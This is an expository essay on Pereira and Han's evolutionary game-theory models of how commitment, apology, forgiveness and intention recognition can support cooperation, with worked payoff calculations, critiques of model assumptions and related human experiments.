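# Pereira and Han's evolutionary models of commitment, apology, guilt and intention recognition

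## How can a model test whether a moral behaviour could evolve?

Evolutionary game theory is the study of how strategies spread or die out in a population whose members tend to copy whoever earns more. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) traces it to 1973, when John Maynard Smith and George Price worked out the mathematics of contests between animals. Since about 2011, a small group of computer scientists has applied it to moral behaviour. They define a rule for a player to follow, such as apologising after a defection or refusing to play without a prior agreement, and calculate whether the rule spreads when other players try to exploit it.

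The group began with The Anh Han's doctorate under Luís Moniz Pereira, a pioneer of logic programming at the Universidade Nova de Lisboa. In *Intention Recognition, Commitment and Their Roles in the Evolution of Cooperation*, Han (2012) first built software that guesses what a person intends from their first few actions, then asked whether such an ability could spread among self-interested players. Francisco C. Santos, also in Lisbon, guided the evolutionary half of the work. Tom Lenaerts sat on the examining committee, and Han later joined his laboratory in Brussels. The four have published together ever since, sometimes with other co-authors.

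Pereira divides machine ethics into two realms, as Han and Pereira explain in *Evolutionary Machine Ethics*. Work on the individual realm studies how one agent reasons about what is permissible. It uses logic programming, in which a programmer states facts and rules and the computer derives what follows. Work on the collective realm uses evolutionary game theory to study how norms emerge among many agents. The models of commitment, apology and guilt belong to the collective realm. Their agents have no feelings, and most do very little thinking. A "guilty" agent follows a rule about when to accept a lower payoff.

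Pereira calls the subject the "machinery of morality", a phrase in the subtitle of *Machine Ethics* (2020), which he wrote with the philosophy teacher António Barata Lopes. He had used a similar phrase in the title of a 2019 lecture, *On Morals for Machines & The Machinery of Morals*. In the book's opening chapter, Pereira and Lopes call it "moral machinery". They argue that morality consists of rules, that these rules are mechanisms societies adopt as instruments, and that once people understand a mechanism well enough, they are close to being able to export it to a machine. The argument is partly a bet that what matters about apology or guilt is its effect on conduct, whether a brain or a machine produces it. Han and Pereira defend this assumption by appeal to functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its role in producing behaviour. Someone who thinks guilt requires felt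 pain can still use the results, but as results about rules of conduct.

In a review of the book, White (2020) found surprisingly little about the computer programs on which its conclusions are based. Han's thesis is a better source for the models because it describes the method in full.

### The game

To cooperate, in the simplest version, is to pay a cost so that somebody else gets a benefit. The donation game puts two players in that position at once. Each decides, without knowing the other's choice, whether to pay c and thereby give the partner b, where b is larger than c and both are above zero. A player's own payoff is then:

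| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | b − c | −c |
| **Player defects** | b | 0 |

Suppose cooperating in the donation game costs a player c = 1 and gives the partner b = 2. Against a cooperator, a player earns 2 by defecting and 1 by cooperating. Against a defector, a player earns 0 by defecting and loses 1 by cooperating. Defecting is better by c in both cases, so a player who cares only about its own payoff has no reason to find out what the partner will do. But two defectors earn 0 each, while two cooperators earn 1 each. The donation game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma.

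In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the same two players meet repeatedly. After each round, another follows with probability w, so the average number of rounds is 1/(1 − w), or ten when w = 0.9. A player can base its cooperation on what the partner did before, and defection no longer wins automatically. Han used the repeated game to study intention recognition and the single-round game, in which only the agreement itself deters defection, to study commitment.

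### From payoffs to long-run shares

Take a population of N players, each with one strategy, and suppose that only two strategies, A and B, are present. Everyone plays everyone else. If k players use A, the average payoff of an A player is

Π_A(k) = [(k − 1) × (A's payoff against A) + (N − k) × (A's payoff against B)] / (N − 1),

with k − 1 instead of k because nobody plays against themselves. How well a strategy does therefore depends on the company it keeps.

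Next comes imitation. At each step the model picks one player at random, and then a second for the first to compare itself with. The first adopts the second's strategy with a probability that follows the Fermi rule, a formula from statistical physics:

probability of copying = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × payoff difference)).

The payoff difference is the second player's average payoff minus the first's. The parameter β, the intensity of selection, sets how strongly that difference affects the chance that the first player copies the second. If the second player earns 1 more, the chance is about 0.52 at β = 0.1 and 0.73 at β = 1. At β = 0 it is one half whatever the players earn. Players sometimes copy someone who is doing worse, so the process always involves some luck. If the second player earns 1 less, the chance is about 0.48 at β = 0.1 and 0.27 at β = 1. Han interprets the rule as social learning,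 though the mathematics would be the same if successful players left more offspring.

Without mutation, such a population always ends up uniform, because chance eventually removes one of the two strategies. The modellers therefore add mutation, in which a player very occasionally switches to a strategy picked at random. They assume mutations are so rare that each mutant has either taken over or died out before the next one appears. No more than two strategies are then ever present together, so the modellers only need to calculate, for each pair, how likely a single mutant playing one strategy is to take over a population playing the other.

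*Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation* supplied an exact answer under the Fermi rule. For one A player among N − 1 B players, the takeover probability is

1 / [1 + λ(1) + λ(1)λ(2) + … + λ(1)λ(2)…λ(N − 1)], where λ(j) = exp(−β × [Π_A(j) − Π_B(j)]).

When j players use A, λ(j) is the chance that their number falls by one divided by the chance that it rises by one. If the strategies earn the same, every λ is 1, the bracket adds up to N, and a mutant takes over the population with probability 1/N, or 0.01 for 100 players. Selection favours a mutant whose probability of taking over is higher than 1/N.

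In a single-round donation game with b = 2, c = 1, β = 0.1 and 100 players, a lone defector among cooperators takes over with a probability of about 0.097, nearly ten times the neutral probability. But a lone cooperator among defectors takes over only about four times in a million.

The last step uses the takeover probabilities to predict the stationary distribution, which is the share of time that the population spends in each uniform state over the long run. The population jumps from one uniform state to another at rates set by those probabilities. With two strategies, the ratio of the shares equals the ratio of the two takeover probabilities, so in this example the population spends about 99.996 per cent of its time defecting. With more strategies, the calculation needs a matrix, and assumes that a mutant is equally likely to adopt any strategy not in use. When a paper in this literature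 reports 80 per cent cooperation from such a calculation, the figure is usually the share of time spent cooperating, not the share of players cooperating at a given moment.

### Tit-for-tat, with and without mistakes

There is a quick test that avoids most of this arithmetic. Strategy A is risk-dominant against B when one A player is likelier to take over a population of B than one B player a population of A. In a large population that happens when

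(A against A) + (A against B) > (B against A) + (B against B),

or, put differently, when A earns more than B in a population split evenly between them. As *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (2008) explains, the link between this inequality and the takeover probabilities holds under the Fermi rule at any intensity of selection. For some other imitation processes it holds only when selection is weak.

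The standard candidate is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and afterwards repeats whatever the partner did last. It won both of the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organised around 1980. Set it against a constant defector for ten rounds, again with b = 2 and c = 1:

| Total over ten rounds | Against tit-for-tat | Against constant defector |
|---|---|---|
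| **Tit-for-tat earns** | 10 | −1 |
| **Constant defector earns** | 2 | 0 |

Tit-for-tat loses 1 to the defector in the opening round and then stops giving. The payoffs in its row add up to 9 and those in the defector's row to 2, so tit-for-tat is risk-dominant. With these payoffs, the same holds for any match longer than three rounds; at three rounds the two sums tie.

With 100 players, β = 0.1 and payoffs averaged per round, the full formula gives a lone tit-for-tat player a probability of about 0.018 of taking over a population of defectors, against 0.0006 for the reverse. The population therefore spends about 97 per cent of its time in tit-for-tat. The probability of 0.018 is still small because, until there are 13 tit-for-tat players, they meet too few of their own kind and each earns less than the defectors do. They have to get from 1 to 13 by luck. A lone defector among tit-for-tat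 players needs the same sort of luck to get from 1 to 88. Risk-dominance compares the chances of these two takeovers, but does not show how long either will take.

All of this assumes that players do what they intend to do. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake in round three, the partner copies the defection in round four, while the first player copies the partner's earlier cooperation. They then swap roles every round. Each alternately gains 2 and loses 1, so over a ten-round match each earns 6 instead of 10. Only a second mistake can break this pattern, and it may equally well lead to mutual defection as restore cooperation. If both players err with some fixed probability α, the noise of the model, then over a long enough match their average payoff falls to half that of steady cooperation, even when α is tiny.

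Han points to another weakness of tit-for-tat. In a population of tit-for-tat players, a mutant who always cooperates does as well as everyone else, so it can spread by chance alone. Once unconditional cooperators are common, defectors can exploit them.

Two well-known alternatives to tit-for-tat reduce the damage done by mistakes. Generous tit-for-tat sometimes cooperates even after a defection, which breaks the chain of retaliation but does not prevent the drift towards unconditional cooperation. Win-stay-lose-shift repeats its last move after a good result and changes it after a bad one. Two such players resume cooperation two rounds after a mistake, but a constant defector can exploit the strategy every second round. The apology models address the same problem by adding an explicit payment after the mistake.

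### What a positive result means

A behaviour that does well in the stationary distribution can spread among the strategies the modeller included, at the payoffs the modeller chose, and the result depends on both. García and Traulsen point out in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* that modellers in this field typically pick the strategies by hand, and that the choice can alter the results considerably. In the earlier example, tit-for-tat's 97 per cent comes from a contest with one opponent. The model left out the unconditional cooperator, which would have undermined tit-for-tat.

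A model's result can also depend on how it treats mutation. In *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation* (2012), García and Traulsen re-examined two classic results, one on reciprocity in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and one on players who give up some of their own payoff to punish free-riders in a group. When they dropped the assumption that every strategy is equally likely to mutate into every other, the plausible alternatives they tried produced less cooperation in both cases. Han's thesis assumes uniform mutation, so this finding is directly relevant to its method. Han, Pereira and colleagues acknowledge a further limit in *Emergence of Cooperation via Intention Recognition, Commitment, and Apology* (2015), where players can swap one ready-made strategy for another but cannot build a new one out of parts.

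A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews was harsher about another book in the genre, *The Structural Evolution of Morality*. The reviewer dismissed its chapters on particular moral behaviours as exercises with "toy games, with no systematic relevance to reality", and wanted the author to look at experiments instead. The demand for experiments is fair, but the dismissal seems too strong, at least for models that find conditions under which a plausible idea fails. It is useful to know, for example, that a readiness to apologise does not help cooperation in some populations, because it sounds obvious that it should.

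The models cannot show how a behaviour actually evolved. They contain no dates, genes or ancestral environments, and a behaviour that could have spread in one way may in fact have spread in another. Pereira is not always careful about this. *The Carousel of Ethical Machinery* moves from the finding that guilt is useful in a simulated population to the conclusion that this is why evolution made people capable of it. The simulation supports the claim that guilt is useful under stated conditions, but it provides no evidence about why people evolved the capacity for it.

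In *Employing AI to Better Understand Our Morals*, Pereira, Han and Lopes (2021) interpret moral problems in terms of which strategies survive and outcompete the rest. This makes the problems computable, but survival is a poor test of whether conduct is right, since constant defection outcompetes other strategies in the single-round donation game.

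## When do agreements and reading intentions lead to cooperation?

A tit-for-tat player responds only to its partner's last move, so it treats a single mistake the same way as habitual defection. In 2011 Han, Pereira and Santos published two models in which a player looks further back to predict whether its partner intends to cooperate or defect. They called this intention recognition. The "intention" is a tendency inferred from past moves, and the models assume nothing about the partner's thoughts.

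In *Intention Recognition Promotes The Emergence of Cooperation*, Han, Pereira and Santos used a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables linked by conditional probabilities, to model how a player infers its partner's intention from the partner's moves. In this network, how often the player has cooperated affects how much the partner trusts it, trust affects the partner's intention, and the intention affects the partner's moves.

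The calculation boils down to a short rule. Over the rounds the player remembers, let P be the number of times it cooperated minus the number of times it defected, and let Q be the same count for its partner. The player cooperates when

sP + Q ≥ 0,

where s lies between 0 and 1 and rises with the player's optimism that a trusting partner will cooperate. Suppose two such players remember two rounds and have been cooperating until one defects by mistake. The one who slipped has P = 0 and Q = 2, and the other has P = 2 and Q = 0. Neither sum is negative, so both cooperate in the next round and the mistake does no further damage. Against a constant defector, the player gives once and then stops, as tit-for-tat does.

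Han and colleagues tested this recogniser, tit-for-tat and win-stay-lose-shift separately, each in a population of 100 with unconditional cooperators and constant defectors. Matches lasted ten rounds on average. The table gives the share of time the population spent in each of the three strategies.

| Strategy added | b/c = 2, β = 0.1, 1% mistakes | b/c = 3, β = 1, 10% mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| **Intention recogniser** | 68% | 91% |
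| **Tit-for-tat** | 54% | 10% |
| **Win-stay-lose-shift** | 4% | 0% |

The recogniser also came first when all five strategies were present. But its rule doesn't detect a partner who defects every second round. Q is 0 over any two rounds with that partner, so the recogniser keeps cooperating. With b = 2 and c = 1, the partner averages 1.5 a round, while two recognisers earn 1 each. Han and colleagues also tried memories of six and ten rounds, but Q would still be 0. They didn't include an alternating player among the opponents, so the results don't show how much harm one would do.

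The other 2011 player, from Han, Pereira and Santos's *The Role of Intention Recognition in The Evolution of Cooperative Behavior*, uses a corpus of stored games played by unconditional cooperators, constant defectors, tit-for-tat and win-stay-lose-shift. It finds the strategy most likely to have produced its partner's moves, then chooses the reply that earned most against that strategy in the corpus. In tests with 5 per cent mistakes, it identified the right strategy 82 per cent of the time. It almost never missed a constant defector, but it was right about win-stay-lose-shift only 58 per cent of the time.

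Against any partner that starts by cooperating, this player cooperates twice and defects in the third round. The defection distinguishes tit-for-tat, which retaliates, from an unconditional cooperator, which does not. The player then resumes cooperation with tit-for-tat and exploits the unconditional cooperator for the rest of the match. This exploitation stops the drift towards unconditional cooperation that undermines tit-for-tat, but it is an odd trait in a model of moral behaviour.

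In simulations that began with equal numbers of recognisers, unconditional cooperators and constant defectors, the recognisers always took over once b was about 1.4 times c. Tit-for-tat needed a ratio of about 2.1, and win-stay-lose-shift never took over at any ratio up to 2.4. Recognisers also won in a larger mix of six strategies, with a double share of constant defectors. When Han and colleagues removed the recognisers from that mix, the defectors won. These results are good, but the conditions favoured recognisers, because their corpus covered nearly all the strategies they met and their extra reasoning did not reduce their payoff.

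### An agreement before a single game

Both recognisers need a history of interactions, which two strangers who will meet only once don't have. In *Good Agreements Make Good Friends*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2013) studied whether an agreement made beforehand could get such strangers to cooperate.

Their central strategy is the proposer, who offers every partner an agreement to cooperate. If the partner accepts, the proposer pays the arrangement cost ε and cooperates. If the partner refuses, the proposer won't play, and both earn nothing. A partner who accepts and then defects must pay the proposer compensation δ. When two proposers meet, only one has to set up the agreement, so each pays ε/2 on average.

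The four other strategies differ in how they respond:

- The cooperator accepts, and cooperates with or without an agreement.
- The defector refuses every agreement and defects whenever it plays.
- The fake committer accepts and defects anyway.
- The free-rider accepts and cooperates when someone else pays for the agreement, but never proposes one and otherwise defects.

The payoffs from meeting a proposer are then:

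| Partner | Proposer earns | Partner earns |
|---|---|---|
| **Proposer** | b − c − ε/2 | b − c − ε/2 |
| **Cooperator** | b − c − ε | b − c |
| **Defector** | 0 | 0 |
| **Fake committer** | δ − c − ε | b − δ |
| **Free-rider** | b − c − ε | b − c |

Two defectors earn nothing from each other. Nor do two fake committers or two free-riders, because nobody proposes and everybody defects. That is all the risk-dominance test needs. Proposers pass it against free-riders, meaning they earn more in an evenly split population, when

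(b − c − ε/2) + (b − c − ε) > (b − c) + 0, or ε < 2(b − c)/3.

Against fake committers the condition is

(b − c − ε/2) + (δ − c − ε) > (b − δ) + 0, or δ > c + 3ε/4.

To beat defectors, proposers only need the cost of an agreement, ε, to be below 2(b − c), which is a looser limit than the one for beating free-riders. So the cost has to be low enough for proposers to beat free-riders, who keep agreements without bearing that cost, and the compensation has to be large enough for proposers to beat players who break agreements.

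With b = 2 and c = 1, ε must stay below 0.67. At ε = 0.5, the compensation δ must be above 1.375. At that threshold, a cheated proposer still loses 0.125 and the fake committer gains 0.625, so compensation doesn't have to cover the victim's full loss. Proposers make up the difference when they meet each other, and fake committers get nothing from each other.

In the calculations by Han and colleagues, with 100 players, β = 0.1 and δ = 4, the population consisted of proposers most of the time as long as ε was small. Free-riders took over once ε passed its limit. Raising δ well above its own threshold made little difference, since players who keep their agreements never pay it. Even in good conditions, cooperators can replace proposers, because they never pay for an agreement and so earn slightly more. Defectors then exploit the cooperators, and proposers displace the defectors.

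The free-riders' advantage comes entirely from letting others pay. Han and colleagues addressed this by adding a proposer who asks the partner to pay half the cost and refuses to play otherwise. A free-rider who won't pay gets nothing, while one who pays earns b − c − ε/2, the same as the proposer earns from the encounter, and still earns nothing from other free-riders. The limit on ε therefore triples to 2(b − c), or 2 in the example, and the required compensation falls to c + ε/4.

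Near the higher limit, ε = 2, two proposers cooperate but end up hardly better off than two defectors, because together they spend almost 2 on an agreement that brings them 2 in total.

### Agreements against punishment

Costly punishment is the better-known way to support cooperation in a single game. A punisher cooperates, then gives up some of its own payoff to reduce that of anyone who defected. Han and colleagues found that when neither method took much from the player using it, punishment had to take about 14 from a defector, who could gain at most 2 in their game, to match the cooperation that agreements produced.

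Much of the difference comes from how the first few players using each method fare. Defectors all refuse a lone proposer, so it earns the same as they do. A lone punisher cooperates with every defector, gets nothing back, and then lowers its own payoff further by punishing each of them. A small group of punishers can overcome this disadvantage only if the penalty is very large.

At high costs the ranking reverses. Free-riders displace the proposers, but they defect when nobody offers them an agreement, so punishers penalize them as heavily as any other defector. A separate drawback of punishment is that players can also use it against cooperators, whereas only someone who has accepted an agreement can owe compensation under it.

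### Proposing only when in doubt

People seldom ask a close friend for a contract, partly because they already know what the friend will do. Han, Santos and colleagues (2015) used this idea to combine intention recognition and commitment in one strategy, in *Synergy between intention recognition and commitments in cooperation dilemmas*. The player predicts whether its partner will cooperate and gives the prediction a confidence between 0 and 1. If the confidence is above a threshold θ, the player cooperates with an expected cooperator and defects against an expected defector. If the confidence is below θ, the player proposes an agreement.

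In the model, every level of confidence is equally likely, so a player with θ = 0.6 proposes in 60 per cent of its encounters. Raising the threshold makes a player spend payoff on more agreements with partners who would have cooperated anyway, while lowering it makes the player act on poorer guesses, which defectors can exploit. Han and colleagues generally found that an intermediate threshold worked best, and the best threshold was lower when cooperation was worth more or predictions were more accurate.

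The combined strategy had its largest advantage over plain proposers when agreements were expensive or compensation was low, the two situations in which plain proposers fail. Free-riders profit only if someone else pays for an agreement, and the combined player often doesn't offer one. Fake committers profit by signing an agreement and then cheating, but a combined player who confidently expects this defects instead. If ε is too high or the predictions are too inaccurate, free-riders take over again.

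Two assumptions bias the comparison. The first is that the probability of a correct prediction equals the player's confidence multiplied by a constant r. If r = 1, a player with a confidence of 0.2 is right only 20% of the time, whereas random guessing between the two possible answers would be right half the time. This makes a low confidence threshold look worse than it should. In a variant with a more efficient predictor, Han and colleagues found that prediction alone did quite well. The second assumption favours the combined strategy. When a player using it meets a plain proposer, the plain proposer always moves first and bears the whole arrangement cost, on the grounds that the other player is still making its prediction.

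### Who makes the cheat pay?

The 2013 model depends on fake committers handing over the compensation δ after they have already taken the benefit, which they have no reason to do in a single game. Han and colleagues answered that if the victim collects only with probability p, the average compensation is p × δ, and proposers succeed as long as p × δ satisfies the original condition on δ. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 4, collecting slightly more than one time in three is enough.

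The arithmetic is right and shows that enforcement can work even when it is inconsistent, but it doesn't explain why p should be above zero. Someone has to find the cheat and make them pay more than they gained, and the model includes neither that person nor the effort this takes.

In *Institutional Incentives for the Evolution of Committed Cooperation*, Han (2022) modelled an institution that enforces agreements with a budget of u per player. An agreement exists only if both players join, and they split its cost. The institution spends its budget either on rewarding players who keep the agreement or on fining those who break it. The model includes all eight combinations of joining or not, cooperating or not under an agreement, and cooperating or not without one.

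With b = 2 and c = 1, fines and rewards both require u to be above 1. Fines then make the players who join and cooperate risk-dominant over the defecting strategies up to ε = 2, while rewards do so up to ε = 2(1 + u), which is 6 when u = 2. Rewards give people who would refuse to join a reason to do so, whereas fines don't affect them. Han also found that spending part of the budget on paying people just to join often raised cooperation further. The improvement was larger when the rest of the budget went on fines.

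These figures make rewards look better than they should. An institution that fines cheats spends almost nothing once most people comply, but one that rewards compliance must keep paying everyone. At u = 2, it pays each player 2 to secure cooperation worth 1 to that player. Han acknowledges that rewards may cost more when compliance is common. The model sets the budget and the joining cost independently, so the institution may not be able to afford its own policy.

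Krellner and Han (2025), in *Words are not Wind*, removed compensation. Two players make a public promise to cooperate only if each thinks the other is trustworthy. Everyone else thinks better of a player who keeps the promise and worse of one who breaks it, and ignores how players act when they haven't made a promise. A player who breaks a promise keeps the gain from defecting but loses future partners.

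The last part of the rule solves an old problem with reputation. In many earlier models, defecting against a bad person is acceptable, so observers who disagree about who is bad also disagree about who behaved well. Under this rule, observers only need to know whether there was a promise. A player can also turn down a suspicious partner without damaging its own reputation.

Krellner and Han combined three rules for promising (always, never, or only with trusted partners) with three for cooperating (always, never, or only after a promise). Their simulations of 100 players started with only defectors. In their standard setting, cooperation usually rose above 70 per cent wherever b − c was greater than each player's cost for the joint promise. The most common strategy was to promise only to trusted partners and keep those promises.

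Some cheats survived because observers occasionally misread an action. Careful players therefore sometimes turned away honest partners and lost the benefit. More trusting players avoided that loss and spread, and fakers exploited them. The most successful fakers also checked reputations, because only an honest partner was worth cheating. When b was very large, trusting players became more common, then fakers did too, and cooperation fell somewhat.

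Cooperation doesn't strictly need a court, but in this model it does need very good information. Every player observes every interaction and always knows whether a promise was made. When benefits were high, raising the rate of misread actions from 1 to 5 per cent noticeably reduced cooperation. Krellner and Han leave open whether the result holds when people miss some interactions or are wrong about who promised what, as would be normal in any large group.

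### When everyone can walk away

In the 2013 model, only proposers can decline to play, and they earn no more by declining than they would from mutual defection. Song and Han (2025), in *Emergence of Cooperation and Commitment in Optional Prisoner's Dilemma*, let every player leave, even after accepting an agreement, and receive a payoff between those for mutual defection and mutual cooperation. Their basic agreement has a cost but no compensation.

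The option to leave made players slightly more willing to accept agreements but did not make them cooperate. When agreements had even a small cost, cooperation fell almost to zero and most players left. Accepting is easy when players can safely leave, so acceptance is weak evidence of what a player will do next.

Song and Han then added rewards under two rules. The strict rule rewards only players who accept an agreement and cooperate. The flexible rule rewards anyone who accepts and doesn't defect, including those who leave. When the exit payoff was low, a reward of about 0.75 under the strict rule was enough to make cooperation the main outcome. The flexible rule produced less cooperation because some players accepted, collected the reward and left. It could still give the population a higher total payoff when the exit payoff was high and the reward budget was small. Under both rules, high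 agreement costs could lead to widespread cooperation but a net loss. The 2013 model has a similar but milder problem near its upper limit on ε.

### Agreements among people

Experiments can test whether people respond to the incentives in these models, though not whether proposers would spread through a population. One way to avoid the enforcement problem is to collect the money first. Bracht and Feltovich (2007) tried this with the trust game, in which an investor hands over money and an allocator decides whether to share the proceeds. Before the investor chose, the allocator placed a sum in escrow and would lose it by keeping all the proceeds. Outcomes were efficient when allocators chose a high enough sum. When they didn't, investors still put in substantial amounts, but much less, and investment declined over time. This fits the idea of a threshold for δ, though the people who made no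 large deposit did better at first than purely self-interested players would.

Agreements are harder to make work in groups, because outsiders can benefit from an agreement they never joined. Cherry and McEvoy (2013), in *Enforcing Compliance with Environmental Agreements in the Absence of Strong Institutions*, asked people to decide whether to join an agreement and pay a deposit before contributing to a public good. Members who contributed as agreed got their deposits back. The groups came close to full efficiency when the agreement required everyone to join. When it required only some to join, deposits worked far less well and in some cases were disruptive. The pairwise models don't cover partial membership, because a two-player agreement always needs both players' consent.

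The proposers in those models also don't pay anyone to collect compensation. McEvoy (2008) reported experiments in which members of a coalition could break their commitments and had to finance enforcement themselves. The group provided less of the public good, partly because a stable coalition now needed more members and partly because many members didn't comply. Provision rose significantly when the coalition could form only if everybody joined.

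## When can an apology save an agreement after a mistake?

In a long agreement, even an honest player will eventually defect by mistake. Suppose two players agree to cooperate for a match of ten rounds on average, and each does the opposite of what it intended 10 per cent of the time. Both then cooperate in 81 per cent of rounds. If any defection ends the agreement, the agreement lasts fewer than four rounds on average.

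Han, Pereira and colleagues looked for a remedy in *Why Is It So Hard to Say Sorry?* (2013). Their central strategy is the apologising proposer. Before the first round, it offers its partner a lasting agreement, and if the partner accepts, it pays the arrangement cost ε once. It then tries to cooperate in every round. If it defects by mistake while its partner cooperates, it apologises by paying the partner γ. The agreement requires the partner to do the same. A partner who defects without apologising ends the agreement and owes compensation δ.

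The apologising proposer meets three kinds of defector:

- The refuser never accepts an agreement.
- The non-apologiser accepts, defects and doesn't apologise.
- The serial apologiser accepts, defects in every round and apologises every time, which keeps the agreement going.

The paper's main example uses b = 2, c = 1, ε = 1, δ = 2.5 and γ = 2, with a 5 per cent mistake rate and an average of ten rounds. Proposers easily beat refusers because ε is deducted from their payoff only once per match. They would still beat refusers with an ε of up to 18, compared with 2 in the single-round game.

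A serial apologiser turns the long agreement into a string of separate cheats and pays γ for each one. The condition for beating it therefore looks like the earlier condition on compensation in a single round:

γ > c + 3ε(1 − w) / [4(1 − 2α)],

where 1 − w spreads the arrangement cost over the match and 1 − 2α adjusts for mistakes. In the example, γ must be above about 1.08. At γ = 2, a serial apologiser gives back nearly everything it takes and earns about 0.05 a round, while its partner earns 0.85.

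The condition for beating non-apologisers, as published, requires δ to be above about 2.15. The example meets all three conditions. Han and colleagues then removed the agreement, leaving a player who apologises but can't collect compensation. The table gives the share of time the population spent in each strategy.

| Strategy | Apology with agreements | Apology alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Player who apologises for mistakes** | 75% | 23% |
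| **Non-apologiser** | 6% | 48% |
| **Refuser (constant defector)** | 10% | 18% |
| **Serial apologiser** | 5% | 8% |
| **Unconditional cooperator** | 4% | 0% |
| **Cooperator who never apologises for mistakes** | not included | 2% |

The apologising proposer also did better than tit-for-tat, generous tit-for-tat and win-stay-lose-shift when they all competed together, at mistake rates up to 20 per cent. When the apologising proposer was left out, defectors took over.

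### Why apology alone did badly

Without compensation, a non-apologiser keeps what it gained by cheating and loses only some future cooperation. That loss deters it only if cooperation is very valuable. Han and colleagues calculated that b has to be more than 6c, and pointed out that tit-for-tat already does well in a game that favours cooperation this strongly.

The paper's own payoff table gives a lower figure. If nobody makes mistakes, an apologiser earns b − c a round with another apologiser and −c/(1 + w) with a non-apologiser, who earns b/(1 + w). The apologiser is risk-dominant when

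(b − c) − c/(1 + w) > b/(1 + w), or b > c(2 + w)/w.

That is about 3.2c in a ten-round match and close to 3c in a very long one. The published condition seems to include c twice. The same correction lowers the δ required in the example from 2.15 to about 0.77. At b = 2, apology alone still loses to non-apologisers, but apology with an agreement still wins.

The 1 + w in these payoffs is a bigger problem. According to the paper, the players stop interacting after a defection without an apology, so a non-apologiser would gain b once in ten rounds, or 0.1b a round. The table instead lists 0.53b, which it would earn if its victim withdrew for one round, cooperated again, and kept repeating this. If the victim left for good, apology alone would beat non-apologisers whenever b was above about 1.2c, just as tit-for-tat beats constant defectors. Apology without an agreement is therefore weak largely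 because the victim keeps returning to cooperate.

### Revenge after a breach

Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues (2015), in *Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements*, treated the victim's response as something that could itself evolve. They built each strategy from three choices:

- whether to propose agreements, only accept them, or refuse them;
- whether to cooperate or defect inside an agreement;
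- how to play when there is no agreement or one has ended: always cooperate, always defect, play tit-for-tat, or do the reverse of tit-for-tat.

This gives 20 strategies, since players who refuse agreements don't need a rule for how to behave in one. Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues also compared versions in which players stopped playing after a refusal, after a breach, or after both.

In the model without apologies, the most successful players proposed agreements, cooperated under them, and defected for the rest of the match after a breach. Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues call this revenge. It did better than ending the game because a player who leaves earns nothing more, while one who stays and defects earns b whenever its partner cooperates. Even against another defector, such a player averages 0.1 a round if b = 2, c = 1 and both make mistakes 10 per cent of the time.

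Players in this model therefore give up nothing to take revenge, whereas the punishment that agreements competed with in the single-round game reduced the punisher's own payoff. They also take the same revenge on an honest partner who made a mistake as on a cheat. Even so, agreements backed by revenge produced more cooperation than a game without agreements. Cooperation was highest, at about 60 per cent, when players carried on after both refusals and breaches.

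### The price of forgiveness

Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues then let players apologise by paying γ, and assumed that the victim always forgave a player who paid. They set b = 2, c = 1, ε = 0.25 and δ = 4. When γ was at least c, the best strategy was to propose an agreement, cooperate, and apologise for mistakes. This strategy did best when γ was between c and δ. When mistakes were frequent, it raised cooperation well above the level reached with revenge.

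If γ is below c, cheating and apologising is profitable. At γ = 0.5, a player who defects and apologises every round earns 1.5 a round from a cooperator, who loses 0.5. Forgiveness stops the victim from ending the agreement and collecting δ, so cooperation fell below the level that revenge alone had produced. A free apology is the same as forgiving everyone, which helped only when cooperation was very valuable.

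If γ is above δ, refusing to apologise has an advantage. A player who refuses loses δ for its own mistake but receives the larger γ when its partner makes one. Apologisers can make up for some of this disadvantage because their agreements with each other last longer. At a 10 per cent mistake rate, they stayed ahead until γ was about 7, when revenge became the better strategy again. Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues give the working range as c < γ < δ, but their results suggest that only the lower limit is strict.

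In another version of the model, each player had its own γ, the size of the apology it offered, and its own minimum for forgiving others. Players who demanded more than they offered always did badly, because two such players would reject each other's apologies. Very large apologies also died out. The successful values lay in roughly the same range as before and varied less when mistakes were common.

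### When strategies can coexist

In *When agreement-accepting free-riders are a necessary evil for the evolution of cooperation*, Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues (2017) dropped the assumption that one strategy must take over before another appears. They added small groups of newcomers to a population of 1,000 and let the mixture settle, even if several strategies survived.

This changed the role of acceptors, the free-riders who keep agreements but never propose them. In the single-round game, acceptors and proposers settled into a stable mixture. An acceptor avoids the arrangement cost but earns nothing when it meets another acceptor, so acceptors do well only while they are rare. By the paper's formula, they make up about one player in seven when b = 2, c = 1 and ε = 0.25.

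Proposers need these acceptors only if they must pay ε before knowing whether the partner will agree. In that case, removing the acceptors lets defectors take over. A few proposers among refusers lose ε on every offer and can't spread. Acceptors earn the same as refusers in that population, so they can become common by chance, and later proposers then have partners who will accept their offers. If proposers pay only after the partner has agreed, they can keep out defectors by themselves, and cooperation is slightly higher without acceptors.

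In repeated games, the stable mixtures disappeared and acceptors usually reduced cooperation. They reduced it most when the apology cost, γ, was below about c, the cost of cooperating. In the 2015 study, both proposers and acceptors exploited low apology costs, but in the 2017 model the acceptors took over. They defected, apologised every time, and left their victims to pay the cost of arranging the agreement.

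### Apologies between people

Ohtsubo and Watanabe (2009), in *Do sincere apologies need to be costly?*, give a different reason for an apology to require a sacrifice. In their model, the victim doesn't know whether the offender values the relationship. An apology shows this when the offender gives up more to make it than they gained from the offence, but less than the future cooperation is worth, because only someone who plans to stay would give up that much.

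In this model the victim doesn't need to receive the money, but in the models by Han, Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues the victim does receive it. If the apologiser paid γ and nobody received it, γ would have to exceed 2c rather than c for cooperators to beat serial apologisers, even without mistakes or arrangement costs.

Ohtsubo and Watanabe tested their idea on Japanese students. In two experiments, students read about a friend who had wronged them. They rated the friend's apology as more sincere if the friend also bought them lunch or went to trouble to apologise, for example by changing a flight. In a third experiment, 42 students were told that a partner, who was in fact fictitious, had kept 800 of 1,000 yen and then apologised. Half the students believed that sending the apology had cost the partner 500 yen, which went to the experimenter. Of these 21 students, 1 sent a complaint, compared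 with 7 of the 21 who received a free apology.

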